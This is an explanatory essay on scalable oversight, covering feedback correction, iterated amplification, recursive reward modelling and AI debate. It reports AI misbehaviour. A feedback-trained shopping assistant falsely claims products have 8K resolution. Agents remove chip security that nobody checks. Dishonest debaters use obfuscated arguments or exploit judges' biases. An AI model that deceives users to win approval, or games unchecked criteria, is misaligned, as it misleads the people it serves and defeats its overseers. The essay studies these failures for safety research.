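Nobody has a full list of the features people care about. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model instead, since researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in them. One version of the model would represent what actually happened, and another would represent what the judge thinks happened. The second version could be the same model given only the judge's information, the same model told to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, weaker version from the same training run. Designers would fit the feature weights to the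 judge's scores using the second version, then apply those weights to the first.

Lang and Forré call the simulation of the judge the most speculative part of the plan. A model can imitate a person's mistaken answer while representing the truth internally. The person's blind spot would then be missing from the model's internal representations, where the method needs it. The theory also assumes numerical scores. Comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, and the missing information could distort the result when the representations come from a real AI model. Lang and Forré ran no experiments, so how much this matters is unknown.

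Judges' preferences can also depend on what they believe the system will be able to do after training. Someone may prefer a quick route because they assume the trained agent will follow it perfectly, when a slower route would be better for an agent that makes mistakes. In the human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. Designers can act on this directly by telling judges what the agent can and cannot do.

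### Asking after the consequences

Another way to deal with errors in a judge's forecasts is to remove the need to forecast. When people rate advice as soon as they receive it, they are partly rating how well they expect things to turn out, and the adviser can influence that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had an AI model simulate what the user would do next and what would happen as a result, and asked for the judgement only after showing the simulated outcome.

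They tested this on shopping assistants. The assistant had access to the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model served as the customer, the simulator and the judge. A purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

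With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. One assistant trained this way told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and the true score rose together, and the assistant told the customer that no product in the shop had 8K resolution.

The researchers then had 200 people use assistants trained in these two ways:

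| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally before they learned the outcome. A company that asked for ratings at the end of each conversation would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

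The simulation doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. It may be wrong about whether a television has 8K resolution, but the assistant's sales talk doesn't change what the simulation shows, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. This protection depends on the assistant's task being to give advice. When the output is a transit plan, the simulator has to take the plan as its input, and training can select for plans whose flaws the simulator doesn't reproduce. If the simulator underestimates how often monorails break down, the judges will see a monorail that is more reliable than a real one would be.

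Forecasting a city's traffic over decades is also much harder than checking a product's features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, complicated chains of cause and effect.

Using real consequences avoids the simulator's errors, if they arrive soon enough. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as the consequence. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a longer answer and complains, the model reassesses its answer given the complaint, and training makes the words that now seem mistaken less likely. This catches mistakes that users notice straight away, which ordinary comparisons already handle fairly well.

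### Specialists who rule answers out

A judge who can't say which answer is right may still know that one of them is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is making a patient ill but may be sure it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements, which are called complementary labels.

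Suppose each question has four possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer is theirs. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out a wrong one. Because they pick the specialist at random, the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the three wrong answers.

Now take the questions where the specialist said no, and let A be the system's accuracy on them. When the system is right, it never gives the answer that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the three wrong answers, and there is a one-in-three chance that this is the one ruled out. The proportion of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer, q, is therefore

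q = A + (1 − A) × 2/3 = (2 + A) / 3

which rearranges to

A = 3q − 2

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an accuracy of 70%. A system that is always wrong would still avoid it two times out of three. With K options, accuracy is A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the fraction of the time the system avoids the ruled-out answer.

Ruling out one answer is less informative than giving the right one, so the method needs more labels. At 70% accuracy with four options, it needs nearly four times as many for an equally precise estimate. With 16 options and 22% accuracy, roughly as in one of the tests on Japanese financial reports, it needs about 65 times as many.

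On a set of medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the accuracy measured with all the correct answers. On a broader benchmark, the average was one point off, but individual estimates varied widely. Combining the two kinds of label generally made the estimates steadier. Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones.

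The researchers generated the labels in these experiments from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so every label was correct. Mistakes would matter a great deal, because the formula multiplies them, and collecting more labels would not correct the resulting error. If 5% of the ruled-out answers were actually correct, a system with 70% accuracy would avoid the ruled-out answer 87% of the time instead of 90%, and the formula would put its accuracy at 61%.

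The task also has to be multiple choice. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work could take this form, such as tracing a software fault by asking each team whether it comes from their component. This seems harder to do for a transit plan. An engineer can reject a plan because a tunnel would flood, and an economist can reject one because the city can't afford it, but a plan that no specialist rejects may still be bad.

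### Acting only where two interpretations agree

One proposal, made with the transit problem in mind, is meant to work even if the comparisons never show which interpretation of them is correct. A Bayesian system, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, would keep both "what people approve" and "what people want" as hypotheses and choose only a plan that is acceptable under both.

In the transit example, the approval hypothesis gives the buses, tram and monorail scores of 6, 8 and 9, and the other hypothesis gives them 10, 7 and 2. If an acceptable plan needs at least 7, only the tram is acceptable under both hypotheses. It isn't the best plan under either, but the city can improve an acceptable system later, which it may not be able to do after spending its budget on a monorail. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops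 a general version of this idea, in which the system chooses whatever does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the feedback. This rule would also select the tram.

Requiring agreement is important. If the system instead averaged the scores and gave the approval hypothesis a probability of 90%, the monorail would beat the tram by 8.3 to 7.9. The tram would win only if the probability of "what people want" were above one sixth.

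That hypothesis also has to fit the data. People voted according to what they approve of, so a system that expects them to vote for what they want will soon conclude that they don't want the bus network. A single vote for the monorail over the buses would shift the odds towards the approval hypothesis by a factor of more than 2,800. The system can keep "what people want" as a plausible hypothesis only if it includes an explanation of why people vote against what they want, like the top row of the earlier table. It then predicts the votes as well as the approval hypothesis does, so no number of votes can rule it out.

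But the same is true of the bottom row, in which people vote for whatever they want less. If the system has to satisfy that hypothesis too, none of the three plans is acceptable. Someone has to decide which hypotheses to take seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that they can't do so from the votes and a preference for simple explanations alone.

It is enough that each plan people would have good reason to reject is ruled out by at least one of the system's hypotheses about what they want, even if none of those hypotheses is exactly right. Designers could test this by choosing a plan using half of the hypotheses and checking it against the other half. But if all the hypotheses were learned from the same judges, they may all fail to rule out plans with the same flaw, and a search through thousands of plans is likely to find one.

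## Building a stronger judge from a person and AI helpers

All of these corrections start with the choices of a person who looks at a transit plan alone. In 2018, Paul Christiano's group at OpenAI and Jan Leike's group at DeepMind made similar arguments for giving that person help, in separate papers. If someone can't judge a plan unaided, they argued, the training signal should come from that person working with AI assistants. Researchers call methods with this aim scalable oversight.

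This kind of help could fix one of the mistakes in the transit example. If assistants worked out the benefit of each bus route, the judges could read the total and would no longer underrate the buses.

But training the assistants also requires a judge. Both proposals therefore start by training models on tasks that people can already do or judge, use those models to help with slightly harder tasks, and repeat.

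### Iterated amplification

The method that Christiano and colleagues proposed has three components. H is a human expert, X is the model in training, and Amplify(X) is H working with several copies of X. Given a question Q that is too hard to answer directly, H asks a subquestion Q₁, reads X's answer, asks Q₂, and continues for a fixed number of steps, k. H then answers Q:

Amplify(X) on Q = H's answer after seeing Q₁, X(Q₁), …, Qₖ, X(Qₖ)

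X learns to give the same answer to Q in one step, without H or the subquestions. This makes X a better helper, so H can use it to answer harder questions, and X then learns from those answers.

The method assumes that the person can break a task into smaller parts and can do the smallest parts themselves. In OpenAI's network security example, the person splits "defend these servers and routers" into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The smallest tasks include deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

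The division doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies of itself working with H even if they do only 10% better than one copy alone. Seven such rounds would nearly double X's performance if each round brought the same gain and X learned all of it. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, and they expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another on a problem that can't be done in parallel, and they have no office politics or conflicting ambitions.

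The process needs a person because nothing outside it defines a good answer. When H decides how much construction noise a faster commute is worth, that value judgement becomes part of the answer, and X learns it along with the facts. The designers don't need a theory of how people err, which the previous section showed can't be learned from choices alone. But X also copies any bias in how H splits questions or weighs the answers.

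### The training loop

Training X takes far more questions than a person could work through, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H's part of the work. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and software records every subquestion and every answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict what H would ask next and what H would finally answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
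4. X learns to predict those answers from the questions alone.

H′ needs much less data than X because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. But it has to keep learning throughout training, because X's answers keep changing and a person who gets nonsense back from a helper will respond differently from one who gets a useful estimate.

At the start, X answers with nonsense, so H is effectively working alone. H can still answer the easiest questions, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones that X gets right, and X learns to answer the harder questions too. At each point, Amplify(X) is a little better than X, and X is learning to catch up.

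### One transit question in 4,096 pieces

Suppose H has to say which of two transit plans is better, and splits the question into four. Each of those splits into four more, and so on for six levels. The table follows one path down the tree. The first four questions come from an example by Christiano and colleagues, and the last three are invented.

| Level | Number of questions | One of them |
|---|---|---|
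| Top | 1 | Which plan is better? |
| 1 | 4 | Which plan costs more in total? |
| 2 | 16 | What will each plan cost to build? |
| 3 | 64 | What did comparable projects cost? |
| 4 | 256 | What did one other city pay for its tram? |
| 5 | 1,024 | How much of that went on tunnels? |
| 6 | 4,096 | What did the city's accounts record for tunnelling in 2015? |

The whole tree contains 5,461 questions. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 910 hours, or 23 working weeks, to compare a single pair of plans. Training on 10,000 pairs this way would require about 41 million answers at the bottom level alone.

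Iterated amplification avoids this by training X one level at a time. X first learns to answer bottom-level questions from H's own answers. To produce a training example for level 5, H or H′ then asks X four bottom-level questions and combines the answers. Once X can answer level-5 questions directly, without splitting them, an example for level 4 also takes only four calls to X. The same holds at every higher level. With 10,000 examples at each of the six levels above the bottom, the total is 240,000 calls to X.

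This saving depends on X learning to answer new questions of a kind it has seen before. If its direct answers at level 5 are worse than those it would reach by splitting the questions again, its answers at level 4 get worse too. Training covers questions from all levels at once, and X masters the easier ones first.

If everything works, X approximates the answer that a team of 5,461 copies of H would give. X doesn't need to reproduce the team's procedure, because the tree only generates training data. It may learn shortcuts that treat a plan as a whole, as an experienced planner might. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving an interesting problem in pieces can be very inefficient.

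H never has to read the whole plan either, even if it is a design document hundreds of pages long. A person can often see how to split a question about a document without reading all of it. H can look up small parts when needed and leave the rest to X.

### The 2018 experiments

In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues used five puzzles with known solutions and wrote a program to play the part of H in place of a person. The program could split each question but didn't use the known solution. OpenAI explained that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype and that using real people would have introduced complications.

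| Puzzle | Question for the model | Calls to the program playing H |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where does an item end up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times? | 7,000 |
| Chain of definitions | What is the value of one variable, given 64 definitions that refer to each other? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all six-digit binary codes matching a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |
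| Shortest path | How many steps apart are two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains a given point? | 20,000 |

For the shuffle, the program splits "where is this item after 40 shuffles?" into "where is it after 20?" and "where does an item in that position end up after 20 more?" Splitting until each question covers one shuffle would take 40 lookups, but X learned to give the answer directly.

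In the shortest-path task, by contrast, the program didn't always reduce the question to a smaller one. To find the first step on a route, it queried X for that same step, got an alternative by querying X again or picking a random neighbour, and kept whichever was closer to the destination. Even when X's answers were guesses, the better of two candidates was slightly better than a single guess, and X could learn from that.

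On all five puzzles, X learned almost as quickly as a similar model trained on correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program. This reduces what an expert has to supply but not the total work. X still trained on a very large number of answers, which the system generated itself, and each question took about twice as much computation.

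It wasn't obvious in advance that this would work, because X learned from H′ and its own earlier answers, H′ learned to respond to X's changing answers, and neither was given the correct answers to the questions X was learning. The experiments show that this loop can be stable. But the program always split questions correctly and always got correct answers about simple facts, such as whether two points are linked, and a person comparing transit plans can't count on either.

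Christiano and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their experiments. A program did the splitting, so the experiments didn't test whether people can split real tasks or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would do it. The puzzles all had computable answers, unlike the tasks the method is meant for. X learned by imitation, but they suspect that many important applications would instead learn a reward from Amplify(X) and train X to maximise it. Finally, the training questions covered every subquestion that could come up. In a realistic setting the designers would have to ensure this, and a transit plan could raise questions nobody had thought to include.

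### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues looked for a way to keep the reward model used in RLHF accurate when people can't judge the output. Their method, recursive reward modelling, trains a sequence of agents. People judge the first agent, A₁, unaided. After that, each agent Aₖ₋₁ helps them judge the next agent, Aₖ. The helper might summarise a long document, supply missing information or solve part of the problem.

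In the Future of Life Institute podcast *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike gave the example of an agent that designs a computer chip. Its plan is huge and too complicated for even an expert to understand in full, but the user knows what matters in a chip. Leike mentioned speed and thermal properties, and a buyer would presumably also care how long the chip lasts and whether it is secure.

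The user trains separate helpers to assess a chip's speed, heat, lifetime and security. The speed helper might predict the chip's score on a standard test, and the heat helper might report how hot each part gets. The lifetime helper could estimate when parts will wear out, and the security helper could look for ways to steal data. The user reads the four reports and decides which of two designs is better, and these decisions train the reward model for the chip designer.

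A report on heat may itself be hard to judge. In that case, the user asks what makes such a report good and plans simpler helpers to check those things, repeating this until the tasks are simple enough to judge directly. The user then trains the helpers, starting with the simplest. Running the whole tree of people and helpers on every design would be far too slow, so one reward model learns to predict the tree's verdict, and the chip designer trains against that model.

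The 2018 paper illustrates the method with a novelist and a researcher. Judging a fantasy novel means reading all of it, but helpers could summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and comment on the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, though few could write the novel. *Scalable agent alignment* (Leike, 2019) turned the researcher example into a checklist. Helpers check whether a paper is well written and novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. The user approves the paper if the helpers answer "yes" to the first three questions and "not applicable" to the one about proofs.

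These examples assume that checking each part is easier than producing the whole. If a helper's task were as hard as designing the chip, training the helper would be no easier than training the designer.

Leike and colleagues also describe the method in terms of logic. Ordinary reward modelling looks for an output x that the user approves of, which they write as ∃x φ(x), meaning "there is an x for which φ is true". Adding a helper gives ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning "there is an x such that, for every y, φ is true". Suppose x is a transit plan, y is an objection to it, and φ is true if the plan survives the objection. One agent looks for a plan that survives every objection, the helper looks for the most damaging objection, and the user only has to judge whether the plan survives that one. Each further agent can add another layer of "there is" or "for every", and mathematicians can express nearly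 every statement they care about with a finite number of layers. This suggests that the method could cover a wide range of tasks, but the analogy assumes that the helper finds the most damaging objection, and a trained helper may miss it.

In 2019, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that recursive reward modelling was only at the "idea stage". A good test needs a task too hard for people to judge unaided but easy enough for the AI systems of the time. Leike suggested chess with an amateur judge who can't quickly tell whether a position is checkmate. A helper could make checkmate much easier to see by colouring the squares under attack. The experiment would show how the judge's occasional mistakes affect training, but he thought simpler experiments could show that too, and machines could already play chess.

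### Why the list of checks must be complete

Suppose the user of the chip designer forgets about security. Here are two designs, each scored out of 10 on the four criteria:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 7 | 9 |
| Heat | 7 | 7 |
| Lifetime | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 7 | 1 |
| Total without security | 21 | 24 |
| Total with security | 28 | 25 |

With only three of the four helpers, B looks 3 points better than A, and by the Bradley–Terry formula the user picks B 95% of the time. With all four, A is 3 points better, and the user picks A 95% of the time. The three reports are accurate and the user weighs them correctly, so the error comes only from the missing fourth report.

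Leike and colleagues warn that if the user fails to assess some aspect of the result, the agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, if the user doesn't assess a chip's security, training would leave it to chance if security had no effect on speed. But protections against data theft can slow the chip down, so the agent gets a higher reward by removing them, and more intensive training removes more of them.

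A list that includes every criterion can still miss how they interact. A chip may be fast when it is cool and stay cool when it runs slowly, so the speed and heat helpers can both report good results that the chip can't achieve at the same time. Chip engineers in the Siemens survey faced growing risk from such interactions. OpenAI's network example includes a separate subquestion about how the two kinds of attack might interact. The number of pairs to check rises from six with four criteria to 190 with twenty.

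One remedy is to train one agent to propose the list of checks and another to point out what the list omits. The user then only has to recognise an omission, which is easier than thinking of it. Leike and colleagues also suggest judging the lists by how the finished products turn out, though a transit plan would take ten years to judge this way. In 2019 Leike expected human experts to write the lists at first, and thought this would work for many tasks with three to five levels of helpers. Beyond that, people might no longer know how to split up the evaluation.

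The method of Christiano and colleagues needs less from the split, because the subanswers only have to help a little. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they train X in different ways. When X learns by imitation, a forgotten consideration makes its answers worse, but X doesn't search for answers that exploit the omission, as an agent trained to raise a reward does. Christiano and colleagues suggested using iterated amplification to supply a reward in important applications. If it did so for designing transit systems, its questions would have to be just as complete.

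Yin and colleagues present their specialists as an alternative for tasks that are hard to split into parts, but nobody would catch a flaw outside every specialist's field.

### What the person supplies

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that uses a reward model in place of imitation, but the person does a different job in the two methods.

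| | Iterated amplification, as tested in 2018 | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| What the person splits | The question | The evaluation of an output |
| What the person supplies | Subquestions, and an answer built from the subanswers | A list of criteria, and judgements based on the helpers' reports |
| What the person can do unaided | Answer the smallest questions | Judge the simplest outputs |
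| How the model learns | It imitates the answers of the person and helpers | It tries to score well on a reward model of their judgements |

The difference affects what the system can discover. An imitator is trained to give the answer that H and the helpers would have given, so it can't do much better than them in any one round. An agent that trains on a reward can find a design that none of them would have thought of, much as AlphaGo found Move 37, but it can also find a flawed design that none of them would have thought to check for.

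Leike also wanted a method for agents that act in the world. In the interview, he said that researchers at OpenAI and Ought, a research organisation, focused more on systems that answer questions. A city could ask such a system which of two transit plans is better, or it could train an agent to draw up plans and use the system's answers as the agent's reward.

Both methods ultimately rely on judgements that people can make reliably. Leike thought recursive reward modelling would suit moral philosophy poorly, because helpers could check whether a book was novel or interesting, but nobody could say whether it had changed people's values in the right direction. The transit question has the same problem wherever the answer depends on values, such as when weighing savings today against costs in thirty years. Christiano and colleagues leave such judgements to H and hope that X will learn them.

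### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced language models trained with the structure of iterated amplification but without the person. The company calls its method "iterated distillation and amplification", another name for iterated amplification. It amplifies a model by giving it more computation, for example by letting it reason at length, check its answers or try several times. It then distills the result by training the model to reach the improved answer with less computation, and repeats the cycle.

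Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended this to a model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The model matched DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with 60% shorter reasoning, and the whole series cost less than $3.5 million to train. This is good evidence that a large model can learn from the results of its own extra work. The company calls the method an alignment strategy, but the benchmarks it reports measure ability. In the 2018 method, the goal came from a person's decisions about how to split questions and weigh the answers, but Deep Cogito's description of its loop includes no such step.

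*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that kept a person involved but split up a different part of the task. The goal was to help non-experts say what kind of website they need. The system turns a vague request into a tree of small decisions, such as how the site's visitors should log in, and asks the user to choose or rank options, or to answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each group of questions, it records the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, a language model writes a detailed specification.

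In the main tests, another language model played the user. It had a complete list of requirements in mind but began with a short request. The score is the proportion of those requirements that the final specification met:

| Model writing the specification | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
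| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline 54% improvement is for Gemini and compares the tree with free conversation, which did worse than asking no questions. Against the coding tool, the improvement is 19%. For Claude it is only about 4%. The researchers also hired one real non-expert for ten cases, and the specifications again improved as the person answered more questions.

They then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. Penalising it each time the simulated user answered "don't care" raised the score from 52.7% to 53.6%. On the three parts of the specification left out of training, the average fell by about one point, though it rose slightly when GPT-5 handled the writing and the tree. The larger gain came from adding a reward for how well the result matched the user's hidden requirements, which brought the overall score to 55.9%, but a real non-expert couldn't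 have provided the information this reward relied on.

The simulated user had an exact list of preferences, and the system only had to draw them out. Someone planning a transit network has no such list and would often have to answer "don't know" to questions about bottlenecks or interest rates. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system can amplify an early misunderstanding, because each answer shapes later questions. They don't intend it for safety-critical work.

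In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team hadn't made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing its scalable oversight research on them for a good part of 2025. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels don't benefit from reasoning. If so, a judge with helpers would do little better on those tasks than a judge who relied on a first impression, and researchers would need different tasks to test whether the helpers help.

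## Having AI systems argue before a human judge

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling both rely on a person to decide what to ask. If the person forgets to ask about a chip's security, no helper has a reason to bring it up. In debate, a second AI system raises such problems, because it is rewarded for exposing what is wrong with the first one's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) argued that a judge who can't assess a whole design may still be able to assess the one point on which the two systems end up disagreeing.

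### The game

Irving and colleagues call the two debaters Alice and Bob. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice and Bob see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. A human judge reads the debate and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so the two can't both profit by cooperating.

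Alice and Bob choose their own answers, so they may give the same one, and neither has to defend something false. Both can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as the program AlphaZero did with Go. As in RLHF, a reward model can replace the human judge in most training debates. After training, users need only the opening answer.

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy. If Alice proposes the second-best transit plan, Bob can propose the best one and win, so Alice's only safe opening is the best plan. The judge can make some mistakes. As long as an honest debater beats any dishonest one more than half the time, lying loses on average, and training should push both debaters towards honesty.

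Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether the claim holds in a given setting. In their own small test, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels in total to an image classifier that served as the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six that the programs chose. The 88.9% result came from debates in which the program arguing for a false digit had to name that digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, accuracy was only 74.4%.

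### One debate about a transit plan

Suppose Alice proposes the monorail from the earlier example and Bob proposes the bus network. The judge leans toward the monorail. Bob objects that it would be out of service too often for people to rely on it. Alice answers that the same trains ran 99% of the time in another city last year. Bob replies that this figure leaves out the weeks when the operator closed the line for repairs, and Alice denies it. Bob cites a footnote on page 212 of the operator's annual report. The judge opens the report, reads that the figure excludes planned closures, and declares Bob the winner.

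The judge has checked one footnote but has not studied the routes, the costs or the construction schedule. Bob could have attacked any of these, but chose the point that Alice was least able to defend. If the trains had been reliable, Bob would have lost this argument. The judge can therefore treat one argument as evidence about all the arguments the debaters could have had. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

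This works only if the final point matters as much as Bob says. If the closures lower the figure from 99% to 98%, Bob is right about the footnote but may still be wrong about the plan. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack weak evidence only when a debater has overstated it. But they note that people often find such probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

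For debate to work, the judge also has to accept the footnote on page 212. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so someone who loves the monorail may find a reason to ignore it. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges or taking a majority vote, but a vote won't help if the judges share the bias. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute has found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in their judges, according to FAR.AI's summary of the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*.

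### Why each round reaches harder questions

To show how much a weak judge could learn from a debate, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

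Without any help, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a system may also show it a proof short enough to check, the judge can settle the questions in NP. For example, a timetable that serves every stop with 200 buses may be very hard to find, but it is easy to check. Ordinary RLHF also works at the level of NP.

Now suppose the city wants a bus network that still gets everyone to work within an hour whichever 100 of its 1,000 roads flood. Alice can propose a network, but there are more than 10¹³⁹ possible floods, too many to check. In a debate, Bob names the flood that would do the most damage, and the judge checks only that one, because a network that survives the worst flood survives all the others.

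| Statements in the debate | Form of the question | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is this true? | Does this timetable serve every stop? | P |
| 1 | Is there an x? | Is there a timetable that serves every stop with 200 buses? | NP |
| 2 | Is there an x that works for all y? | Is there a network that works whichever 100 roads flood? | Σ₂P |
| 3 | Is there an x such that for all y there is a z? | Is there a network that the city can make work by rerouting buses, whichever 100 roads flood? | Σ₃P |

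As in recursive reward modelling, each further step adds a "there is" or a "for all" to the question. In debate, each "there is" is a move by Alice, each "for all" is a move by Bob, and the judge checks a single case at the end. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a game with a limited number of moves, where a player asks whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another good move, and so on until the game ends.

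A debate about a count can work the same way. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million, of which 41,538 are below 500,000. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks the addition and tests whether that one number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

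Irving and colleagues present all this as an analogy, and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The prime-counting example shows why, since Bob has to know which half is wrong and may have to count the primes to find out.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with people as the debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to use a vague term and settle on its meaning later. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater that doesn't know which way the debate went, so the copy may contradict the debater.

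One trick still worked after every change. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew to be wrong, although neither could say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose Alice claims that the monorail would cost less than the buses and supports this with an estimate that has 4,096 items, one of which is badly wrong. Bob knows from other cities' experience that the total can't be right, but every item looks plausible. If Bob challenges one at random, he has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the error. The judge would have to check half the items to have an even chance of finding it.

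The judge can't just side with Bob either, because even if Alice's estimate were correct, a dishonest Bob could claim that such a long calculation must contain an error. Checking individual steps doesn't help the judge much, since almost all of them are right even when the argument is dishonest.

Such arguments are not hard to make. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue for that subclaim, then repeat the process. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has gathered enough false premises to support almost anything.

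More capable debaters would not necessarily solve the problem, as an example from cryptography shows. When two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, are multiplied together, a quick test proves that the product is not prime, but no known method finds the two factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that the product is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these statements is false, but an opponent who could always tell which could find the factors and break a common form of encryption. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust such arguments. They were more worried by the physics debates, where honest and dishonest arguments looked alike.

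The PSPACE result avoids the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few of them. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. For example, an experienced planner may be justifiably sure that a route will fail but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano expected iterated amplification to have the same limitation.

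### Writing the argument out in full

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob goes through it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. This would expose the false cost estimate if Alice had to show her working for each of the 4,096 items. A machine can easily go through all of them.

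The method is called doubly efficient because it saves work for both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater can win with only slightly more computation than the written argument requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same no matter how long the argument is.

People don't always agree about a step, so one version of the method uses probabilities. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study as badly flawed. Alice has to predict what share of people would agree with leaving it out, say 75%. If Bob challenges this prediction, the researchers ask a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The number of people needed depends on how much small errors in such predictions could affect the conclusion. It doesn't grow with the length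 of the argument, but with the constants in the published proof, even a favourable case takes millions of ratings, though proofs of this kind rarely try to keep such numbers small.

The theorems assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are mostly right. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some steps. Such errors are the central difficulty with tasks that are hard to supervise.

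The argument also has to be short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. For example, a planner might form a hunch about a route in a few seconds but need thousands of pages to justify it.

### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting up the argument, but gave Bob an easier job. Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be wrong, rather than find the flaw.

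1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob gives the probability that it is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and bets that it is too high or too low.
4. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice bets that Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low. Before the last round, she wins if it is off in that direction from the probability implied by Bob's probabilities for the claim's parts, and in the last round, if it is off in that direction from the human judgement.

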